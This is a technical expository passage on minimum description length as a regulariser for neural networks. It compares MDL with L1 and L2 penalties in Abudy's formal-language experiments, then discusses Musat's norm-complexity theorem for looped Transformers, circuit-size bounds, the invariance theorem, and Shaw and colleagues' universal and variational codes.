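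On Dyck-2, training with MDL shortened the code for the network by 252 bits and lengthened the code for the training strings by only 9. The resulting network had a better MDL score but worse predictions, an outcome Lan and colleagues had considered conceivable but unlikely. There was probably too little training data to favour exact probabilities. When Abudy kept the wiring fixed, training with MDL produced a 490-bit network with no measurable gap, so exact probabilities take about 163 more bits than the 327-bit approximation. The approximation uses between 0.02 and 0.05 extra bits per string, depending on whether one uses the test or the training figures. The exact network would therefore have the shorter total only above a threshold of between 3,500 and 9,300 strings. This fits the earlier result with 20,000 strings, where the hand-built stack had the shorter total.

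### The strength of the penalties

A comparison of regularisers depends on how strongly each one acts. L1 and L2 need a coefficient, λ, to set this strength, but MDL does not, because both of its terms are in bits. Abudy writes the objective for the genetic runs as |D:H| plus the penalty, and gives a value for λ (λ = 1) only for the later gradient descent runs.

The genetic search always discards the worse of two networks, so the golden network can disappear only after a network with a better score has appeared. On Dyck-1, the network that won under L1 encoded the data in 56 fewer bits than the golden network, but the sum of its absolute weights was 18.6 higher. It would have lost if λ had been above about 3, so the natural reading is that λ was 1.

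With |D:H| in bits, λ = 1 corresponds to a Gaussian code of width 0.85 or a Laplace code of width 1.44. Both widths are reasonable for weights mostly between 1 and 3, but the penalties leave out the constant number of bits that these codes use for every weight. The search can add connections here, and that constant would have penalised each added connection. The first experiment therefore tests norm penalties as people use them, and doesn't show which network the full Gaussian code would have selected.

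The penalties also seem to have ignored the biases. For the golden aⁿbⁿ network, Abudy lists an L1 value of 7 and an L2 value of 15, which are the sums of the absolute values and of the squares of its four connection weights, 2, −3, 1 and 1. One of its three biases is −15, and the square of that bias alone would have added 225 to the L2 value. Leaving biases out is common practice, but it means the search could adjust them freely under L1 and L2, while MDL counted every digit.

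A stronger L1 or L2 penalty would not have kept the golden networks for four of the six languages. On Toy-English, for example, the L1 winner encoded the training strings in 23 fewer bits than the golden network, and its absolute weights added up to 15 instead of 49. Because the winner is better on both terms, raising λ only widens its lead. A larger λ could have made the golden network score better than the winner only on the two bracket languages.

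A stronger penalty could still have selected a different network that generalises well. With the wiring fixed, the search with L1 found a network for aⁿbⁿ with a gap of 0.2% and no zero probabilities. Its weights add up to 3.96, against 5.46 for the L1 winner in the first experiment, but it needs 31 more bits to encode the training strings. It would score better than that winner if λ were above about 20. People normally tune λ on held-out data, but Abudy didn't vary it, so the tables may understate what a well-tuned L1 penalty can do.

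### Weights alone

Abudy argues that designers do choose architectures by training candidates with L1 and L2, but one could object that these penalties are meant for training a fixed network, not for choosing its wiring. To avoid this issue, Abudy also ran a second experiment in which every network in the starting population was a copy of the golden network and only weights and biases could change. The gaps are again in per cent.

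| Language | MDL result, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 239 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 490 | 0.0 | 2.8* | 11.2* | 19.5* |
| Arithmetic | 635 | 0.1 | 0.4* | 5.1* | 21.3* |
| Toy-English | 552 | 0.8 | 12.7* | 39.3* | 38.4* |

For the first two languages, the choice of objective makes practically no difference, even when there is no penalty. Their golden networks are small and the connections are already in the right places, so there is little room to memorise. The larger hand-built networks leave much more room. On Toy-English, the run with no penalty saved 74 bits on the training strings and ended with a gap of 38.4%. The L2 penalty did nothing to prevent this, while MDL shortened the network from 870 bits to 552 and kept the gap below 1%.

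This seems to be the best evidence in the thesis for |H| as a regulariser. The networks did not come from an MDL search, and the missing constant for each weight cannot explain the result because the number of connections was fixed. The neglected biases and the single value of λ could still explain it, at least in part.

With the wiring fixed, MDL's networks for Dyck-2 and Toy-English predicted new strings better than when it was free to change the wiring, but their total description lengths were higher, by 154 and 144 bits. With only 500 training strings, the objective favours compact approximations, and the fixed wiring happened to rule out some of them.

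Each figure comes from a single run on one sample of strings, and chance in the search clearly affected the results. On Toy-English under L1 with λ = 1, the search that could change only weights reached a total of 2,214, while the search that could also change the wiring stopped at 2,224. Every network available to the first search was also available to the second, so the second had not found its minimum. An error of this size would hardly matter for a gap of 12%, but differences of a few tenths of a per cent mean little without repeated runs.

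### Gradient descent from the golden weights

Norm penalties may need gradient descent to work well, since some researchers think that gradient descent itself favours solutions that generalise. Abudy's third experiment tests this on the three languages whose golden networks have differentiable activations. Training started from the golden weights with either no penalty, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty, using λ = 1 for both penalties. The experiment leaves out MDL because it has no gradient. The gaps are in per cent.

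| Language | Golden network | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The gap grew in every run, and the penalties made it grow more. The cause was underfitting, since in five of the six runs with a penalty, even the training strings took more bits at the end than at the beginning. A penalty that worsens the fit to the training data is too strong for the task. A weaker one should give results closer to those without a penalty, where the gap grew by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

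The runs were also short, at 1,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 10^−4. If each epoch was one step, no weight could move by much more than 0.1. The L2 value of the aⁿbⁿ network fell from 719 to 708, about the drop expected if each weight had shrunk by 0.1. So the experiment shows the direction in which the penalties move the weights, but not where longer training would have ended.

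That direction was predictable, because at an exact solution the cross-entropy is nearly flat while the L2 penalty still pulls every non-zero weight towards zero. Any positive λ must therefore move the weights at least slightly. |H| keeps a network in place because almost any small change to a simple fraction makes it jump. Testing only whether the network stays in place thus favours jagged codes over smooth ones, so the size of the gap matters more than the fact that the weights moved.

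Abudy argues that gradient descent cannot repair a flawed objective. When gradient descent generalises well, it may do so because it minimises the objective only partially, and an objective worth minimising fully would be better. The LSTM results give this some support, since the best of the 3,360 networks relied on early stopping and still failed at 73. For someone who has to train a network, though, an imperfect objective with an efficient optimiser can easily be more useful than a better objective that only a genetic search can minimise.

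Each genetic run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to search for a network with at most a few dozen connections, while the gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. Abudy expects that MDL would also help Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but has not tested this. The thesis proposes either faster hardware and software for searches without gradients, or differentiable approximations to |H|. Shaw and colleagues have worked on the theory of such objectives for Transformers.

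## When small weights do imply a short description

In Abudy's experiments, L1 and L2 often gave a wrong network a better score than a correct one. But in 2026 Musat proved that for looped Transformers whose weights lie on a fixed grid, a norm penalty ranks functions almost as Kolmogorov complexity does.

A looped Transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly until one of its outputs signals it to stop. It can therefore compute for as long as a task requires without more weights. In Musat's model, each pass also adds a blank position to the context, which gives the network more memory. Every weight is a whole multiple of a spacing δ.

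Let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ stand for the sum of |w|^p over all weights w, so that p = 1 gives the L1 penalty and p = 2 the L2 penalty. Among all the looped Transformers that compute a function f, take the one for which this sum is smallest. Then

‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Dividing by δᵖ measures the weights in grid steps. A weight of δ counts as 1, and a weight of 3δ counts as 3 under L1 and as 9 under L2.

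This supports norm penalties better than their equivalence to a Gaussian or Laplace code does, because those codes are arbitrary choices, whereas changing the machine changes K by at most a constant.

### Listing the weights

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose k non-zero weights remain after we delete the unused units. Listing their rows and columns would take about 2 log2 k bits per weight, but the order of the list doesn't matter, so a code for the set of positions needs only about log2 k bits per weight. For 50,000 weights in a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix, the positions take about 853,000 bits, or 17 per weight instead of 31.

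The values of the weights add little to the description length. A weight of mδ adds at least m to the norm in grid steps, while encoding the whole number m takes only about 2 log2 m + 1 bits, plus one for the sign. So the values take at most a few bits per unit of norm, which is negligible next to log2 k when k is very large. The last part of the description is a fixed program that simulates the network.

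If N is the norm in grid steps, K(f) is therefore at most about N log2 N, so N must be at least about K(f)/log2 K(f).

### Storing a program in the pattern of zeros

The second half starts from the shortest program for f and builds a network with a norm close to that minimum. Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a square matrix, where each non-zero entry equals δ, because one non-zero weight per bit would be too many. There are 635,376 ways to place four non-zero entries in an 8 by 8 matrix, so the four can store 19 bits, or nearly five each. A thousand entries in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can store more than 11 bits each.

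A small circuit reads the matrix one entry per pass. It marks the current row and the current column, each with a 1 in the right place and zeros elsewhere. Every row has a ReLU unit, whose input is

(the row's entry in the current column) + (δ if this is the current row) − δ

In the current row, this equals the entry. In every other row it is 0 or −δ, and the ReLU turns both into 0, so the sum over all rows is the entry being read. The column marker then moves one place, and the row marker moves whenever the column marker has reached the end. For a matrix with b rows, the reader needs at most 11b + 10 weights besides the stored entries.

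The reader circuit writes what it reads into the context, one position per pass. Another circuit then decodes the program and runs it by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each position in the context holds one cell of the tape. Three attention heads fetch the machine's current cell and the cells to its left and right. The size of this circuit doesn't depend on the program, and each of its weights can be −1, 0 or 1. Shaw and colleagues also compiled Turing machines into looped Transformers whose weights take only a few values, so a fixed grid doesn't limit which programs these networks can run.

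For long enough programs, the stored entries make up most of the norm. L1 and L2 therefore agree in the limit, because they differ only in how they count weights larger than δ, and the stored entries all equal δ. The first half of the proof holds for both penalties because a non-zero weight counts as at least 1 under either. This agreement is between the smallest possible values of the two penalties, so training with L1 and L2 may still give different networks.

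### How long the program has to be

For a program of n = 1,000,000 bits, n/log2 n is about 50,200. Musat's construction uses a 2,518 by 2,518 matrix with about 375,300 non-zero entries, and the reader adds up to 27,700 weights. Writing the bits directly into a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, with δ for every 1, would take about 500,000 non-zero entries and 11,000 weights for the reader. Musat's construction therefore saves only about a fifth at this length.

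The number of stored entries is log2 n / (log2 n − 4 log2 log2 n) times n/log2 n, and this factor approaches 1 slowly as n grows.

| Program length in bits | n/log2 n | Entries in the construction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 50,200 | 375,300 | 7.5 |
| 10^9 | 33.4 million | 97.2 million | 2.9 |
| 10^12 | 25.1 billion | 53.8 billion | 2.1 |

For a program of 10^100 bits, the ratio would still be 1.11. Part of the excess comes from a rough estimate of how many patterns a matrix allows. By an exact count, about 146,000 entries in the same matrix would be enough for the million bits. If the matrix had about 4,250 rows instead, the entries and the reader together would need about 161,000 weights, still three times the leading term.

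The recipe fails for programs shorter than 65,536 bits, because the matrix it prescribes has fewer cells than the program has bits. Abudy's golden networks all took less than 1,000 bits under the fraction code, so the theorem gives no reason to expect L1 or L2 to preserve them.

These counts are for weights of −1, 0 and 1. On a finer grid, the reader makes up much more of the norm, because about 9b of its weights have size 1 whatever the spacing. If δ is 1/1,024, each of these weights counts as 1,024 under L1 and 1,048,576 under L2. For the million-bit program, they total 23 million under L1 and 24 billion under L2, compared with 375,300 for the stored program. The construction's two norms therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand at this length, although they agree in the limit.

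### What a fixed grid rules out

Abudy and colleagues, among others, argue that a network can memorise data in "small but high-precision weights" without a large norm penalty. Their argument and Musat's theorem are both correct, because they make different assumptions about precision. Musat's assumption rules out a network that stores all of *War and Peace* in one weight. At 11 bits per weight, as on the grid with spacing 1/1,024, storing the novel's 24 million bits in the values alone would take some 2.2 million weights between −1 and 1.

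A theorem of this kind requires the weights to lie on a grid. There are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1 but only finitely many programs up to any given length, so a bound on the size of a fraction does not bound the length of its description. On a grid, only finitely many settings of a given network's weights have a norm below a given bound.

A grid with δ = 2^−24,000,000 would be fine enough to readmit the novel, but the bound on description length, though still true, would then be far too large to rule anything out. The theorem measures weights in grid steps, so a weight of one half would count as 2^23,999,999 under L1.

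Ordinary 32-bit weights have a less extreme version of the same problem. Real hardware has fixed precision, as Musat says, but the values in this format are not evenly spaced. A uniform grid containing all of them would need a spacing of about 10^−45, so a weight of 1 would count as roughly 10^45 under L1 and 10^90 under L2. The theorem is much more informative about language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

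### Calibrating the coefficient

Even where the norm tracks program length, it is proportional to K/log2 K rather than to K. Training with a norm penalty therefore approximates the shortest two-part code only if the coefficient makes up for the missing logarithm. If C is the total length in bits of the best two-part code for the data, Musat shows that the coefficient should be about

λ = log2 C / δᵖ

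with the loss summed over all the examples and measured in bits. As the amount of data grows, provided that the complexity of the best function grows too, the network that minimises this objective gives a total description length whose ratio to C approaches 1.

A single coefficient works for functions of different complexity because its errors are small compared with the total. Suppose C is a million bits and f has a complexity of 1,000 bits. The leading term gives a penalty of 1,000 × log2 1,000,000 / log2 1,000, or 2,000 bits. That is twice the right amount, but the extra 1,000 bits are a thousandth of the total.

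Nobody knows C before finding the best code, so Musat calls the calibration an oracle condition. This may matter little in practice, because the coefficient depends only on the logarithm of C. If C is near a million, overestimating it tenfold changes the coefficient by a sixth.

A more serious problem is that the L2 coefficients people normally use can be far smaller than the calibrated one. The earlier network memorised a million random labels in weights of 1/1,024 and −1/1,024. For that network, an L2 coefficient of 10^−4 on the mean loss amounts to 144 bits per unit of squared weight on the summed loss. The calibrated coefficient would be 20.9 million bits, about 145,000 times larger. With the calibrated coefficient, each weight in the table would add 20 bits to the penalty and save one bit on the labels, so memorising would no longer lower the objective.

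That coefficient would also prevent almost all useful learning from a dataset of this size. A single weight above 0.22 would add more than a million bits, which is as many as the labels take without a network. The corresponding Gaussian prior would have a width of 0.19 grid steps, so nearly all of its probability would lie on a weight of exactly zero. On a grid with only −1, 0 and 1, however, a weight of 1 would add 20 bits. The calibration is thus reasonable for very coarse weights, but on fine grids it would require more data than anyone has.

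The theorem also concerns the best network of any size, not the network that gradient descent finds. No training method comes close to being able to search all architectures and all weights on a grid, and the proof doesn't suggest how to do so. So the theorem neither explains nor contradicts the finding of D'Angelo and colleagues that weight decay helps by changing the course of training.

### Random weights

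Musat has a partial negative result on whether drawing weights at random from a suitable prior produces simple functions, as one might expect if small norms correspond to short programs. The result concerns looped Transformers of increasing size whose weights are all drawn independently from one distribution, which may change with the size of the network.

Suppose first that the average number of non-zero weights stays bounded as the network grows. A network can produce output only if some coordinate of its internal state has both a non-zero weight leading into it and a non-zero weight leading from it to the output. In a large network with few non-zero weights, such a coordinate rarely exists. If an average of 100 weights out of a million are non-zero, the probability that the network ever emits a symbol or halts, on any input, is at most about 2%. This probability falls to zero as the network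 grows.

If the average number of non-zero weights instead grows without limit, the probability of a norm below any fixed bound approaches 0. This result is only partial, because networks with large norms can also compute a simple function, and random draws might still favour that function. The result also doesn't cover priors under which the weights depend on one another.

A prior that depends directly on the norm cannot use a fixed number of bits, c, for each unit of norm. Under such a prior, a network with k non-zero weights of size δ would have a probability proportional to 2^−ck, and there are roughly 2^(k log2 k) such networks. Once k exceeds 2^c (about a thousand weights for c = 10), the total probability of all networks with k weights grows with k, so the sum over all k is infinite. No fixed number of bits per weight therefore satisfies the Kraft inequality for networks of every size,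 which also shows why the coefficient has to grow with the logarithm of the description length.

Ordinary networks without loops, by contrast, are biased against complex functions when their weights are random. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) builds on the finding that, when a ReLU network with random weights computes a function from bits to a bit, the probability of any particular function is at most about 2^(−aK̃ + b), where K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and a and b are constants. Any particular complex function is therefore unlikely, though some simple ones may be unlikely too. The bias held up under different weight distributions in ReLU networks, but the experimenters could change it considerably in networks with tanh activations.

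### Circuits instead of programs

The first half of Musat's proof also applies to networks without loops, since one can list the weights of any network. A small weight norm on a coarse grid therefore implies a short description for ordinary networks too. The converse fails, because a network that uses each layer only once can't run a program for more steps than its layers allow. A more natural measure of complexity for such networks is circuit size, the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function.

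Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to a norm for ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to its input. The weights are real numbers and are not restricted to a grid. In its simpler form, the norm is a sum over all the weights, where each term is the absolute value of a weight multiplied by the effect that a small change in that weight has on the output.

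The link to circuits comes from pruning, which deletes weights at random, but is less likely to delete those with large products, and enlarges the rest to compensate. If the products add up to R, a rough calculation shows that about R²/ε² remaining weights are enough to keep the typical error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 weights, however large the original network. The full proof uses a more complicated weighted L1 norm.

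Multiplying each weight's size by its effect on the output also deals with two problems of the plain L1 norm. First, rescaling a ReLU unit leaves every product unchanged, although this changes the L1 norm. Second, a weight that stores a novel in its digits has an enormous product, however small the weight is, because the slightest change in it alters the output.

Jacot proves bounds in both directions and summarises them as finding a circuit "within a power of 2" of the optimum, meaning that its size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm guarantees one with at most about a million, apart from constants and logarithmic terms. The bounds are for approximation within a tolerance, and they depend on how abruptly the function changes. For example, a step from 0 to 1 needs only a tiny circuit, but no ResNet of bounded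 norm can approximate it arbitrarily well.

The theory mainly concerns hard functions, for which halving the tolerance more than quadruples the number of gates. Jacot shows that a mixture of such functions is at most a constant factor more complex than its components, by a measure based on circuit size. In this sense the problem is close to convex, which is an advantage for training because convex problems have no poor local minima where a search could get stuck. It is still unknown whether gradient descent on an actual ResNet benefits from this.

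Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023) point out in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* that circuit size, unlike program length, does not depend on the choice of a universal machine, and that a circuit, unlike some programs, always finishes, in a time proportional to its number of gates. A small circuit also has a short description. By Jacot's count there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so about 21,500 bits are enough to specify any circuit with 1,000 gates.

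A short program, however, may need a very large circuit. Applying the same scrambling step to an input a billion times takes a few lines of code, but a circuit needs a billion copies of the step unless there is a shortcut. In the looped Transformers of Shaw and colleagues, by contrast, the number of weights does not depend on the running time. Circuit size is closer to KT, a measure that adds a program's running time to its length. According to *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017), circuit size and KT are each at most a fixed power of the other, apart from logarithmic factors.

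A circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, so checking that a string has as many b's as a's takes a separate circuit for each length, and longer strings need larger circuits. The one-unit recurrent network that Lan and colleagues evolved handles every length because it reuses the same few weights for every symbol.

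## Whether there is a best code

The codes described so far differ on which weights count as simple, so |H| may reflect little more than the preferences of whoever chose the code. Algorithmic information theory partly addresses this concern by identifying a class of codes that no other code can beat by more than a fixed number of bits, however much data there is.

### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine if it first reads an interpreter for them. If machine T₁ needs an interpreter of c bits to run programs for T₂, then the shortest program for an object x on T₁ is at most c bits longer than the shortest one on T₂. The same holds in the other direction, so

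|K on T₁ − K on T₂| ≤ c

for every x, where c is now the length of the longer interpreter. This is the invariance theorem.

The argument also applies to ordinary codes. A program can consist of a decoder for the fraction code followed by a network's codeword, so K of the network is at most the length of its codeword plus the length of the decoder. The reverse bound does not hold, because some numbers, such as logarithms, have short programs but long codewords.

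The theorem puts no limit on the size of the constant. Suppose the shortest program for some network on a universal machine U has 5,000 bits. We can define another machine V that outputs this network if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on U. V is also universal. The chosen network takes one bit on V, and everything else takes at most one bit more than on U. The theorem still holds, with a constant of about 5,000 bits, but it gives no reason to prefer U to V on a dataset of 1,000 labels.

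Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose the machine in a non-arbitrary way. He guessed that reasonable candidates would differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits" (quoted in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal*, 2025), which is little compared with the complexity of *War and Peace*. His guess fits the constants for one very small machine, which uses the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built entirely from functions. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, John Tromp (2024) proves that this machine's shortest programs are at most 338 bits longer than the codewords of the Levenshtein code, a standard prefix-free code for whole numbers. In the discussion *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, started by Leuenberger (2024), Tromp gives 784 bits as the constant in a theorem about the complexity of pairs.

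Hundreds of bits are a lot for Abudy's golden networks, which took between 113 and 967 bits. If a change of machine lengthened every network by the same 338 bits, their ranking would stay the same. But the theorem only bounds the change, so it can differ between networks and reverse their ranking. With enough data, a better fit outweighs this difference. If one network encodes each example in 0.01 fewer bits than another, it makes up a disadvantage of 338 bits after 33,800 examples.

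### Universal two-part codes

Shaw and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to complete two-part codes. In their definition, a two-part code M consists of a countable set of hypotheses (for example, all the settings of a network's weights at some finite precision), a rule that turns each hypothesis into a function, and a prior over the hypotheses. Let L_M be the smallest value of |H| + |D:H| that the code allows for a given dataset. The code M is universal if, for every other two-part code M′, there is a constant c such that

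L_M ≤ L_M′ + c

for every dataset. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data.

There is a best code, up to a constant. Its hypotheses are the programs of a universal machine, and a program of n bits has prior probability 2^−n. The description length |H| of a function f is then its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), and by the invariance theorem no other code can describe functions more briefly by more than a constant. A code built on neural networks is universal if, for every computable function f, at least one network computes f and has a description of at most K(f) bits plus a constant.

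Many weight settings compute the same function, and a universal code has to give a short description to at least one of them but may give nearly all the others very long ones. This makes universality easier to achieve, but Shaw and colleagues warn that such a code may be useless for comparing networks trained with some other objective. Those networks will typically be among those with long descriptions. The fraction code had the same difficulty with networks trained by gradient descent.

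Universality is also a stronger property than the one Musat proved for norm penalties. A universal code keeps the total within a constant number of bits of the best total, whereas the norm-penalty result shows only that the ratio of the two approaches 1, which still allows the difference to grow without limit.

No fixed Transformer can provide a universal code, because it has a fixed number of layers and a fixed context, and some programs need more steps or more memory than that. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes for larger and larger Transformers. For each limit R on steps and memory, let K_R(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f within the limit. The family is asymptotically optimal if the code for every R has a minimum of at most

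K_R(f) + |D:f|

for the best function f, plus a constant that is the same for every R and every dataset. As the limit rises, K_R(f) falls to K(f), and the guarantee approaches that of a universal code.

### A Transformer that runs programs

The proof that such a family exists uses a Transformer as an interpreter. Extra positions called prompt tokens are placed before the input, and each holds one cell of a Turing machine's tapes. One number in each prompt token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network) stores a bit of the program as 1 or −1. Each layer carries out one step of the machine. Its attention heads fetch the symbols the machine is reading, and the rest of the layer looks up what the machine does next. All layers share the same weights, so a machine that runs for longer needs more layers but no more weights.

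At the end, the machine has written a fraction for each possible label, as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. Two more layers turn these fractions into the scores that the network uses to compute its probabilities.

Only the table of prompt embeddings grows with the memory limit. Everything else depends on the machine and stays the same for every program. Shaw and colleagues then choose a prior that gives probability 2^−n to the weights that encode a working program of n bits, and zero to all other weights. This makes |H| equal to K_R(f), which completes the proof.

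However, this prior would not work as a training objective, because almost any small change to the weights gives a network with probability zero, which has no codeword. Emulating a Turing machine one step per layer also wastes a Transformer's ability to compute in parallel. Shaw and colleagues treat the emulation as a worst case, which guarantees that the best network's code is never much longer than the best program. They look for a more flexible prior with the same guarantee.

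They also consider storing the program in the layers' weights instead of the prompt. The number of weights in their construction then grows with the square of the program's length, which they suggest may be a problem for methods that compress such matrices. Musat's later construction makes this less worrying because it can read a million bits from a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, so the quadratic growth seems to come from the earlier construction in particular.

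### A learned mixture as the prior

Shaw and colleagues' variational code uses the more flexible prior, a mixture of Gaussians, as in soft weight-sharing. The code length of each weight is therefore the divergence of its distribution from the mixture, and the message also includes the mixture's parameters.

To see why the mixture needs more than one peak, suppose the sender uses the sign of one weight to send a random bit. Under a single Gaussian prior centred on zero, the weight's distribution has to sit to one side of zero and be narrow enough that the sign is rarely wrong. If its mean is r times its standard deviation, this takes at least ½ log2(1 + r²) bits, which is 1.70 bits for one error in a thousand and 2.28 for one in a million. If the prior instead has two very narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, each with half the probability, the sender can pick a peak using exactly one bit, and the sign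 is almost never wrong. A program of a million bits therefore takes a million bits under the two-peaked prior, but more than twice as many under the single Gaussian at one error in a million.

The code is asymptotically optimal under two conditions:

- All layers share their weights, so the number of weights does not grow with the number of steps.
- Large groups of weights share one mixture, so the number of parameters in the prior does not grow with the memory.

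If each weight had its own adjustable prior, that prior could match the weight's distribution, and the information would only move into the prior's parameters.

In the proof, the weights that store program bits share a prior with peaks at −1 and 1, and each takes one bit to encode. The network usually has room for a longer program, but the machine never reads the spare positions, so their weights can be drawn at random from the prior. Their divergence from the prior is then zero, so they take no bits. The remaining weights and the parameters of the prior add a constant, so encoding an n-bit program takes n bits plus that constant.

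The best variational code can even be shorter than the best two-part code, because it doesn't have to single out one function. Suppose 1,024 functions, each with a complexity of 100 bits, fit the data equally well. A two-part code uses 100 bits to specify one of them. A Bayesian code adds up their probabilities, so it needs only 90. Shaw and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the minimum of their variational code lies between the minima of the best Bayesian and the best two-part codes.

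Unlike the prior from the existence proof, the mixture gives some probability to every setting of the weights, and a program can estimate its gradient by drawing random weights. But the guarantee covers only the minimum of this objective, which training still has to find.

### How much simpler codes lose

Shaw and colleagues also derive bounds for more familiar two-part codes, which lack the full guarantee. Here n is the length of the program, S the number of prompt positions and T the number of steps. The bounds leave out a constant for one copy of the interpreter. The last column gives an example for a program of 1,000 bits, a million prompt positions, and 10,000 layers of 10,000 weights each. Where there is no quantisation, the example uses the Gaussian code of width 1 on a grid with spacing 1/1,024.

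| Quantisation | Adaptive prefix length | Shared layers | Bound on the network's length | Example, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | n + log2 S | 1,020 |
| No | Yes | Yes | a multiple of n, + log2 S | 12,070 |
| No | No | Yes | a multiple of S | 11.3 million |
| No | No | No | a multiple of S + a multiple of T | 1.1 billion |

Quantisation here restricts weights to a few agreed values, so a weight holding one bit of the program takes one bit to send, rather than the 12 it takes under the Gaussian code. With an adaptive prefix length, the sender tries different numbers of prompt tokens, keeps the best and states the number, which takes log2 S bits. Without this, the message includes a weight for every position, used or not. If the layers do not share weights, the sender has to transmit the interpreter again for every layer.

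Without these three measures, the length depends on the size of the network and hardly at all on the program. The same is true of ordinary weight decay, whose implicit code adds a constant for every weight. With all three, the length exceeds the ideal by only 20 bits in the example. The code is still not asymptotically optimal, since log2 S grows with the memory, but this would matter in few applications.

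The table is also relevant to prompt optimisation, which keeps a language model's weights fixed and searches for a good sequence of tokens to put before the input. Choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary is a form of quantisation, and one can vary the prompt's length. Shaw and colleagues find the bound fairly encouraging for such methods, although their theorem concerns a different kind of Transformer from the pretrained models people usually prompt.

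### Parity

Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture objective by training Transformers to classify whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. Transformers usually fit this task on the training lengths but fail on longer strings.

A correct network is easy to specify. It reads the string one symbol per layer and flips a stored bit at each 1. Shaw and colleagues compiled this rule into the weights of a 42-layer network, which does not emulate a Turing machine or use its prompt tokens. They compared it with networks of the same kind that started from random weights.

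| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classify every training string correctly. Guessing would give 50% on longer strings, so the trained networks have learned almost nothing that generalises, and the variational objective's four-point lead is small.

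As in Abudy's experiments, comparing the scores of a correct and an incorrect network shows whether the objective or the search is at fault. L1 and L2 mostly gave the incorrect network the better score. On parity, the variational objective ranks the networks correctly, since the message for the correct, hand-set network is about 3,200 times shorter than the trained network's. The search therefore failed to find the better network, just as the genetic search missed the hand-built stack for matched brackets.

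The search did even worse than this comparison suggests. Encoding the 100,000 labels without a network takes about 100,000 bits. A network that ignored its input, with every weight distributed like the prior, would need almost no additional bits. The message at the end of training was about 28 times longer than that network's message.

The way training began may be part of the reason. Shaw and colleagues found that the network fitted the data only if its weights started with very little noise. With their noise of about 0.007 and prior of width 1.15, each weight initially takes nearly 7 bits to encode. When they replaced the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent, the code for the weights shrank only to 2.4 million bits, and the labels then took 158,000 bits, more than they take without a network.

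The objective's true minimum still might not generalise. The hand-set network shows that the minimum is at most about 870 bits, and some shorter network might fit the training strings but fail on longer ones. Abudy's MDL runs on small samples did replace exact networks with shorter approximations. Here, though, each training label a network gets wrong adds at least one bit, so a network with a total below 870 bits must get more than 99% of them right.

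### One broad peak

To study the failed search more closely, Shaw and colleagues used a much smaller problem, in which a network with 16 hidden units has to copy four binary inputs to four outputs. Its 148 weights and biases share a prior with three Gaussian components. A solution constructed by hand needs only the values 0, 20 and −10. The researchers varied the coefficient on the weights' code length across training runs. The total in the table counts both parts in full.

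| Starting weights | Coefficient | Bits for the weights | Bits for the data | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 3 | 2,640 | 2,640 | 54% |
| Random | 0.1 | 32 | 1,900 | 1,930 | 63% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 337 | 100% |
| Random | 0.001 | 288 | 54 | 342 | 100% |
| Set by hand | 0.1 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100% |

With a coefficient of 1, the network learned almost nothing, as in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment. In their experiment, the network that learned nothing had a shorter total description length than the useful one. But this network's total is nearly eight times that of the best trained network, so the search got stuck.

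Shaw and colleagues name the learned prior as one possible cause. In the hand-set solution, the prior has several narrow peaks, and weights at those peaks have short codewords. After training from random weights, the prior's three components had merged into one broad peak, so the mixture no longer saved any code length over a single Gaussian.

This collapse could happen because random weights are widely spread, so the mixture that encodes them most briefly is also broad. Under a broad prior, moving a weight towards a value that other weights share hardly shortens the code, so no clusters form for the components to fit. The collapse is not inevitable, since Nowlan and Hinton's mixtures did fit clusters in a network of 101 weights. Ullrich and colleagues avoided the problem of random weights by starting from networks that were already trained.

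One possible remedy is annealing, which smooths the problem at first and gradually sharpens it. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies this for a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to a target with two peaks. Both components can end up on the same peak, or one can lose its whole share of the probability. Suitable annealing makes these failures less likely. But the target in that study is fixed, whereas a network's weights change while the prior is being fitted to them. Nobody seems to have tried annealing in that setting.

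### Penalties that gradient descent can use

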